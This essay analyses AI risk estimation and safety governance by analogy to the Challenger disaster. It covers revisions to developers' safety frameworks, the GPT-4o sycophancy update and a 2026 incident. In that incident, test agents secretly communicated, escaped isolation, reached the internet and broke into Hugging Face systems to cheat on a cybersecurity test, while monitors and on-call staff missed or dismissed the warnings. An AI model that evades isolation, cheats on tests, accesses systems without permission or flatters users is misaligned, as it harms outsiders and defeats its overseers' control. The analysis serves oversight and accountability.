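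A low average risk can also hide a higher risk under rare conditions. Suppose a model could give dangerous help to people who already have a laboratory and the training to use it, and that such people account for one use in ten million. A billion uses would include only about 100 of theirs. Even if none of those led to harm, the upper bound on the risk for this group would be about 3%, ten million times higher than the bound for everyone. NASA was in a similar position in January 1986, when it had plenty of experience with warm launches but none at 31°F.

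A new model is even harder to judge from an old one's record. A billion conversations with one model are all observations of the same product. If only some training runs produce a model that breaks into other companies' systems when it gets the chance, the relevant sample size is the number of models. A developer that had released 20 models without such a failure could exclude only a risk above 13.9% per release. This calculation also assumes the models are interchangeable, although the next one will probably have abilities that none of the 20 had. The old record is useful to the extent that the new model resembles the old ones, and counting releases can't establish how similar they are.

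The risk of a catastrophe affecting a whole society is most naturally measured per year. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's launch without an AI system causing mass casualties. At the 95% confidence level, that record rules out only an annual risk above 53%. (The rule of three gives 75%, but it is inaccurate for so few years.) Showing from the record alone that the annual risk was below 1% would take about 300 years without such a catastrophe. None of this is reason to think the risk is anywhere near 53%. People who think it is tiny may well be right, but they, like people who think it is high, have to argue from how the systems work and what they can do.

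### Falling rates and rising totals

Developers usually report failures as a percentage of tasks. Suppose that an agent's failure rate drops from 4% to 1% while its users go from 1,000 tasks a day to 10,000. Failures rise from 40 a day to 100, even though each task is a quarter as likely to fail. The total falls only if the rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. Claude Opus's cheating rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, but giving the newer model about 3.4 times as much work would cancel out that drop.

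Whether errors are counted per step or per task also matters, because agents are taking on longer tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step, a 100-step task goes wrong 9.5% of the time. If the error rate per step is halved but the task grows to 1,000 steps, it goes wrong 39% of the time. A developer could truthfully report that its new model made half as many errors per step, while its customers saw tasks go wrong about four times as often.

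The failure rate and the total number of failures are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to hand a task to an agent needs the rate for that kind of task. A regulator, or a company whose servers other people's agents might attack, needs the total and the damage each failure does. A rising total can be acceptable if the benefits have grown faster. If the tenfold increase in tasks brings ten times the benefit, users get four times as much benefit per failure. This argument is strongest when the people who benefit also bear the failures, and much weaker when agents harm outsiders.

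### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last remaining safeguard. It provides evidence about both how often the danger arises and how reliably the last safeguard works. The National Academies' document counts seven shuttle joints in which the primary ring eroded and gas leaked past it. These leaks were clear evidence that the primary ring was unreliable. The secondary ring held every time, which was some evidence that it worked, but seven successes exclude only a failure rate above 35%, and five of the seven were in nozzle joints, which had a different design from the field joint that later failed.

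The same arithmetic applies when a sandbox stops an agent from escaping. If the sandbox has blocked all ten of ten similar attempts, such attempts could still succeed up to 26% of the time. If the developer had expected no attempts, ten blocked ones should probably raise its estimate of the overall danger.

People don't always read near misses this way. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, while their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly from both. They apparently judged the result and gave little weight to the luck behind it.

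Other studies tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, according to the study's supplementary material, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose a riskier option than the others. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had also considered whether participants had reasonably concluded that failure was less likely. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes such choices to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the particular case and too little to how often such cases go wrong.

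A later experiment with real money did not find the same effect. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people watch a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which would cost them 18 units of experimental currency, worth 14.40 euros. In each of 18 rounds they could trade insurance against the loss. In a near loss, the wheel stopped right beside the losing field. Near losses made no significant difference to what participants privately said the insurance was worth to them. When participants traded with one another in a market, buyers became slightly more cautious after a near loss, offering 0.256 units more on top of an average bid of about 2.2.

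The two experiments contradict each other less than they appear to. Everyone at the roulette wheel knew that the chance of losing was exactly 1 in 18, so a near loss gave them no new information, and they were right to ignore it. Heinrich and colleagues also note that the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios, though that criticism may not apply to all of them, since the supplementary material for the 2008 study describes payoffs to students. The experiments also differ in how close the disaster appeared to be, because a wheel that stops one field away from a loss looks like a loss that almost happened.

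Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk if they see a near miss as a disaster that the system withstood, and less if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon's *Close encounters* applies this finding to hurricanes and suggests that, to prepare, people may need to hear how the last storm could have harmed them as well as facts about cost and probability.

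This fits the shuttle well, where people could see a scorched ring that had held as proof of a robust joint or as a warning that the joint had nearly failed. According to the Commission, managers at Thiokol and NASA came to accept the damage as a tolerable flight risk, while Boisjoly and some fellow Thiokol engineers grew more alarmed. An AI developer's staff could likewise come to accept a blocked escape as a tolerable risk, particularly if the incident report stresses that no harm occurred and leaves out what the agent could have reached. However, the experiments tested individuals making isolated choices, whereas a company has engineers whose job is to investigate such events, so the results make it plausible, but do not demonstrate, that near misses encourage drift in organizations.

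### When surviving should change the estimate

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly reply that if a disaster was possible and did not occur, the estimated risk should go down. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts out considering every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely should, after *n* successes and no failures, put the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). For the shuttle, this gives one half before the first flight, one third after it, and 1 in 26 after the twenty-fourth. The first safe flight lowers the estimate by 17 percentage points and the twenty-fourth by only 0.15, so a manager who felt noticeably safer after each late flight was giving that flight too much weight.

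The less likely a dangerous system would have been to succeed, the more confidence a success justifies. A record without known failures is informative when a dangerous system would probably have failed by now and someone would have noticed. Weeks of resisting attack by skilled testers are better evidence of a new model's safety than weeks of answering ordinary questions, because a weak model would probably fail under attack but nearly any model would get through ordinary use. Confidence should fall when a success comes with unexpected damage, since the damage is evidence that the designers have misunderstood something.

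Feynman's account of the main engines contains a good example of justified updating. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. If the failure rate had stayed constant, there would have been only about a 1% chance of three or fewer failures falling in the second half. Engineers had also investigated the failures on special test rigs and apparently fixed many of the causes, which would explain the improvement. Feynman accepted that many of the problems were probably solved, but he still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or a 1 in 500 chance for each engine on each mission. NASA's managers put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000.

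## Have developers loosened their written rules for release?

An AI developer may relax a safety rule for good reasons, or just because it finds the rule too burdensome to keep. NASA, for example, had good reason to trust the shuttle's main engines more after engineers fixed many of their faults. The developer's safety framework is a good place to look for evidence of why a rule changed, because each version has a date and usually a list of changes.

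Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The changelogs in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) list most of the changes the two companies later made to their frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes another change that Anthropic did not list.

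In the table, "looser" means that the new text requires less of the developer than the old text did, whether or not the change was a good one.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Competitors' recent moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | Looser | Shorter deadlines left less time for thorough testing | None cited |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic responds to a model's ability to survive and copy itself with more testing, not automatic safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed | The original level did not justify the safeguards | None cited |
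| Oct 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for competitors' conduct, according to Williams and Freund | Looser | None in the changelog | OpenAI had previewed o1 in September |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind makes some safeguards partly dependent on what other developers do | Looser | They achieve little unless others adopt them | The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1 in January |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs, but stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels | None cited |
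| Apr 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Looser | A rival's release could raise the baseline risk | Anthropic and Google had similar provisions |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from the framework | Looser | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | None cited |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI introduces reports on whether safeguards work | Tighter | Stronger models need reliable safeguards | Anthropic already had similar reports |
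| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Looser | Few employees could steal a model | OpenAI had added its rival provision |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Models might change beliefs in high-stakes settings | OpenAI had removed persuasion |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser | Pausing alone could let careless rivals lead | Anthropic said this had not yet happened |
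| Feb 2026 | Anthropic raises its next threshold for AI research | Looser | Preset levels had proved ambiguous | None cited |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic introduces regular risk reports | Tighter | More transparency | None cited |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request outside reviews | Tighter | None given | None cited |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold and guarantees fewer staff access to unredacted risk reports | Looser | The threshold was hard to define; some information is highly sensitive | None cited |

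### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly add to existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

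The same document makes an exception that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer, and share evidence that it is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

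The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less once an unprotected alternative exists, because someone whom ChatGPT refuses to help with a weapon can use the other model. That may be true in a particular case, but the promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 95% to 60% and still keep its promise. A third developer could then cite OpenAI's lower standard. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

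A rival's carelessness can also influence a release even when OpenAI does not use the exception. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the exception's conditions do not apply to this routine judgement.

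Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, citing Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI (2025) had already announced a new version in February, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, so the revision was not a sudden reaction to those reports. It is unclear whether the plan included the rival provision at that point.

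OpenAI was the last of the three developers to adopt such a provision. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the policy allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added its own version in February 2025. In 19 months, an exception for emergencies had become a normal part of safety frameworks. No company chose that overall outcome, which makes this the clearest example of drift in the three sets of rules. The drift is in what developers permit themselves to do, and it doesn't prove that any of them has used the exception.

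### What OpenAI must do and what it may do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the April 2025 version of the framework binds OpenAI. It borrows a method from the study of how objects shape people's behaviour. For example, a speed bump nearly forces drivers to slow down, while a sign is only a request. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand an action, meaning that nobody can work around it, or request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow it.

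Researchers compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories, to see which risks OpenAI had promised to test for. They found that the framework requests testing for some of the risks in three categories and requires it for none. OpenAI can still test for other risks, and often does. Its tests of o3 and o4-mini also covered hallucination, jailbreaks and deception, but the framework doesn't specify what safeguards those results would require.

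Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for carrying out the framework, and can make decisions without the group or reject its recommendations. The board's safety committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release even very dangerous models.

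This finding about discretion is important, but some of the study's other conclusions are too strong. The study concludes that the framework makes no demands, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of any voluntary policy, however strict, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's is weak. SB 53 has since made such policies enforceable in California, though that doesn't help where the text leaves the choice to the chief executive. The study also describes Sam Altman as co-leading the board's safety committee, based on a May 2024 announcement, but he left that September.

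Coggins and colleagues also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, because it removed that label from the framework. But dropping the label probably changed little in practice, since OpenAI had already released o1 in 2024 after rating it Medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. The study covers only one version of the framework, so it can show how much freedom OpenAI has but not whether that freedom has grown.

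Removing persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks most closely was a bigger change. Fortune described it as turning a mandatory test into a voluntary one. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also introduced five criteria for tracked risks, including that the harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion may well fail those criteria, since propaganda usually works slowly. But OpenAI adopted the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so it was not applying an existing standard.

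### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits that promise.

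Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Many stronger measures are now recommendations, including security that could stop most state-backed attackers from stealing a model.

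Anthropic mainly argues that one developer cannot control the total risk. It says that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

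Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, governments had been slow to act, and some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For the third, it cited a report in which the research organization RAND called its own highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Only the ambiguity is a fault in how Anthropic wrote its rules, since the other two reasons concern the burden of following them.

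Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until its own safety measures are good enough if it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that all competitors with one can make a convincing case that theirs is safe. The promise doesn't apply if several developers are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

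Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would do the same. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have such serious consequences for the company.

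The new policy also adds real obligations. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, and explains why it considers the risks justified. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcomed this but observed that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Outsiders will know more about Anthropic's decisions under the new policy, but they no longer have the clearest rule for judging them.

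### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Some revisions are ordinary maintenance that corrects badly written thresholds. Version 3.0 has a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. The second is easier to achieve, because more productive researchers can still run short of computing power. According to its public change log, Anthropic (2026) specified in April 2026 that it meant the pace of progress.

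An earlier revision is harder to judge. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully complied with its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and, in one area, not designed its tests to show a required sixfold margin between the current model and a dangerous one. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin as a fixed requirement.

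The sequence resembles the one Vaughan described at NASA. Anthropic's reasons were plausible, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. It also began tracking the weaknesses in its testing techniques. But the margin was meant to give warning before a model became dangerous, and that warning was still needed after the margin proved too difficult to measure. Anthropic acknowledged that it might need such predictions in future.

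Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply it. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This may be correct, but the changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard.

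The most difficult case concerns AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with the higher one about compressing two years of progress into one, and turned the requirement for a detailed argument into a recommendation for the industry.

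The timing suggests that Anthropic moved the threshold because its models were about to cross it. However, it had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it said the model was below the threshold. Version 3.0 also added a category for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which requires Anthropic to describe their behaviour and how it monitors them. The new version therefore kept much of the analysis but dropped the duty to show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic could have moved the threshold both because it was ambiguous and because its models were close to it, since the ambiguity would cause little trouble until a model came close. The published documents do not show which reason was decisive.

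In July 2026, Anthropic changed the definition again, so that a model crosses the threshold only if overall AI progress accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools restore that pace, the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement. The new definition suits that purpose, but it would also let AI take over a large share of the company's research without triggering the threshold.

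### Models that developers held back

Developers' conduct has sometimes been stricter than their written rules. In April 2026, soon after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was better at finding them. Anthropic released a safer version that month, and its product manager Dianne Penn called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

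The restriction was costly for Anthropic, and no rule in the framework appears to have required it. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 had removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under assessment. The restriction is therefore good evidence that Anthropic still took severe risks seriously, but weaker evidence about future releases, because Anthropic could choose differently next time without breaking a rule.

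In July 2025, OpenAI also postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that it needed more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that this was the model's second delay. As with GPT-2, OpenAI could not have recalled the model after releasing it.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Here a written rule seems to have changed what a developer did, even without proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

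On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported the pause. OpenAI had begun monitoring all such training with tools for its more capable models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the training itself. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false, they were expected to stop the activity.

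Anthropic argues that a developer cannot safely slow down alone. OpenAI paused for two weeks and evidently could still compete, since it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a pause of a year or more, and OpenAI's pause was too short to test that.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The 2025 text requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, some of Astra's training and testing continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI may have considered those controls adequate, but its statement did not identify them as the Critical standard that the framework still lacked. In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18, 2026, the update was still only planned. On September 3, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety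 overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said it had significantly strengthened the model's protections.

Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standard, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its standards were drifting. But outsiders would need to see the standard to know whether OpenAI is keeping it unchanged.

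## What did developers do with warnings before an incident?

Safety frameworks cover severe risks that developers foresaw. They show less about how a developer reacts when its staff notice something odd that no test covers. OpenAI staff noticed such things before two incidents. In April 2025, the company released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has published accounts of what its staff noticed beforehand and what they decided, in enough detail to compare with Vaughan's five steps from a signal of danger to a launch.

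### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The April update made it sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

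The problem arose in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model toward answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It also included changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

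A small change in the weight given to user approval can reverse which answer training favors. In a made-up example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 25% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.675. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran standard tests, had experienced staff talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The standard test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experienced staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process had no test for it. The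 safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and about a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured user approval, which OpenAI had also used in training the update, alongside other signals. A model that had learned to flatter users in training would also do well in the trial.

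The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Even a quick rollback can't reverse decisions people have already made on the model's advice. That July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined OpenAI's conduct after the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers.

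In its first explanation, on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticized that post as relatively thin, but compared the second, published on May 2, to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and even if user trials looked good.

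Earlier that April, OpenAI had released o3 even though it hallucinated more than o1. Such results did not normally block a launch then, but the new promise allowed them to, which made the policy stricter. However, OpenAI set no maximum hallucination rate, so outsiders still can't tell which results would require it to stop a launch.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, mostly to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, in a version without the safeguards that customers get.

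The warnings began more than six weeks earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the first message between agents to May 12, during a training run. Agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, which became an improvised message board. By May 26 some had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of what OpenAI calls "disallowed internet access". OpenAI does not describe any response.

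On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents carried on, and late on July 4 the shared service failed under the load. On July 5 responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, which OpenAI's investigation attributes to the agents. The company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it had found and reported the main one to the supplier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

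The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's systems, set off an investigation. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own models were responsible and said so publicly on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

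On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the report, the company concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it says the same signals "should have" done so, thereby admitting that the response fell short and not only that an earlier one was possible.

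OpenAI also disclosed that it had not monitored these tests with the software it uses to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. That software already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received an alarm two weeks before the breach.

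### Three decisions against Vaughan's five steps

The table compares the launch of the GPT-4o update and the two best-documented decisions of 2026 with Vaughan's sequence.

| Vaughan's step | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Alert of June 27, 2026 | Compromise of July 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of danger | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders found that an intruder had taken control of a shared service |
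| Official acknowledgement | None for sycophancy | None that OpenAI has described | OpenAI opened a security incident |
| Review | OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good test results | Responders traced the activity to agents under test | Responders investigated, and OpenAI rebuilt the service |
| Official acceptance | OpenAI approved the update | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | OpenAI let testing resume after its repairs |
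| Launch | The rollout began on April 24 | The run continued | Tests restarted on July 7 |

The GPT-4o decision resembles the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. In both cases, experienced people had a worry they could not quantify, while the available numbers supported going ahead. Vaughan's theory, however, requires repeated departures from a standard. The update did depart from a written one, since OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI saw the bad result within days, reversed the decision and made its launch rules stricter.

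On the available evidence, the update was a single bad judgement that OpenAI corrected. That conclusion would change if earlier updates had each made GPT-4o slightly more sycophantic without anyone objecting, which may have happened. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it probably had no series of measurements that could reveal a gradual increase.

In the 2026 case, agents repeatedly violated a clear standard. OpenAI had not allowed them to contact one another, and many were not allowed on the internet either. The work continued after staff saw violations in late May, and the run continued after responders saw them again in late June. By July 5 agents had taken over a shared service, and testing stopped for about two days. OpenAI does not seem to have known of any harm to outsiders during this period, so the earlier violations would have looked like near misses at worst. OpenAI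 later found in its investigation that agents had already used strangers' leaked credentials on Hugging Face's site in May.

The case fits Vaughan's theory less well on official acceptance. NASA's reviewers recorded their acceptance of O-ring erosion, and the agency's elaborate procedures turned that doubtful judgement into an official one. OpenAI has published no comparable decision that unsanctioned communication between agents was acceptable. When it published its report, it was still developing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and staff could apparently let the work continue without anyone making an official judgement.

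The restart on July 7 also differed from a decision to live with a defect, because OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). NASA's engineers had made a similar mistake when a few clean flights followed a damaged one, but OpenAI had less evidence that its repair worked. Its timeline lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. By the method used earlier for shuttle flights, three failures in three attempts rule out only a success rate above 63% for such attempts. OpenAI has not said whether anyone relied on those results.

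Tolerating a violation can also do more damage in AI than in rocketry, because training can reinforce the violation. OpenAI's agents were still in training while they had access to the message board and the internet, and the company found that training sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. In one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorized communication remained about as common but became more serious. Agents trained during that period set up a new message board on July 8, the day after testing resumed. By letting the work continue, OpenAI may have strengthened the behaviour its staff had noticed.

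Like NASA's chart of damaged flights, these two cases include only bad outcomes, so they don't show how often OpenAI sets warnings aside. Testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has sometimes heeded a warning, as when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Estimating how well the company handles warnings would require a list of all of them, including those that weren't followed by an incident.

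### Did the warnings reach anyone who could act?

OpenAI offers a different explanation from normalization. It writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 compromise did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. If so, they did not knowingly accept the risk. This would be a case of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, which can cause an accident without any loosening of standards.

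Several facts support OpenAI's explanation. The violations in May occurred in training runs and those in June and July mostly in cybersecurity tests, so different staff may have been responsible. The company also had no clear rules for escalating this kind of behaviour. Finally, the restart makes more sense if the leaders did not know about the board. They could reasonably repair the weakness and continue if they thought it was the only one agents had exploited, but if they had known that agents had spent weeks teaching one another to get around restrictions, they would have expected them to look for another way.

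OpenAI's accounts of the board are not entirely consistent. Axios, reporting on OpenAI's talk at a security conference in early August, wrote that the company had cleared the message board and patched the weakness by July 6. This sounds as if OpenAI knew in July what the board was. Three weeks later, OpenAI described the clearing as a "side effect" of rebuilding the service. Both accounts can be true, because a team can erase something without understanding it, and Axios was summarizing a talk.

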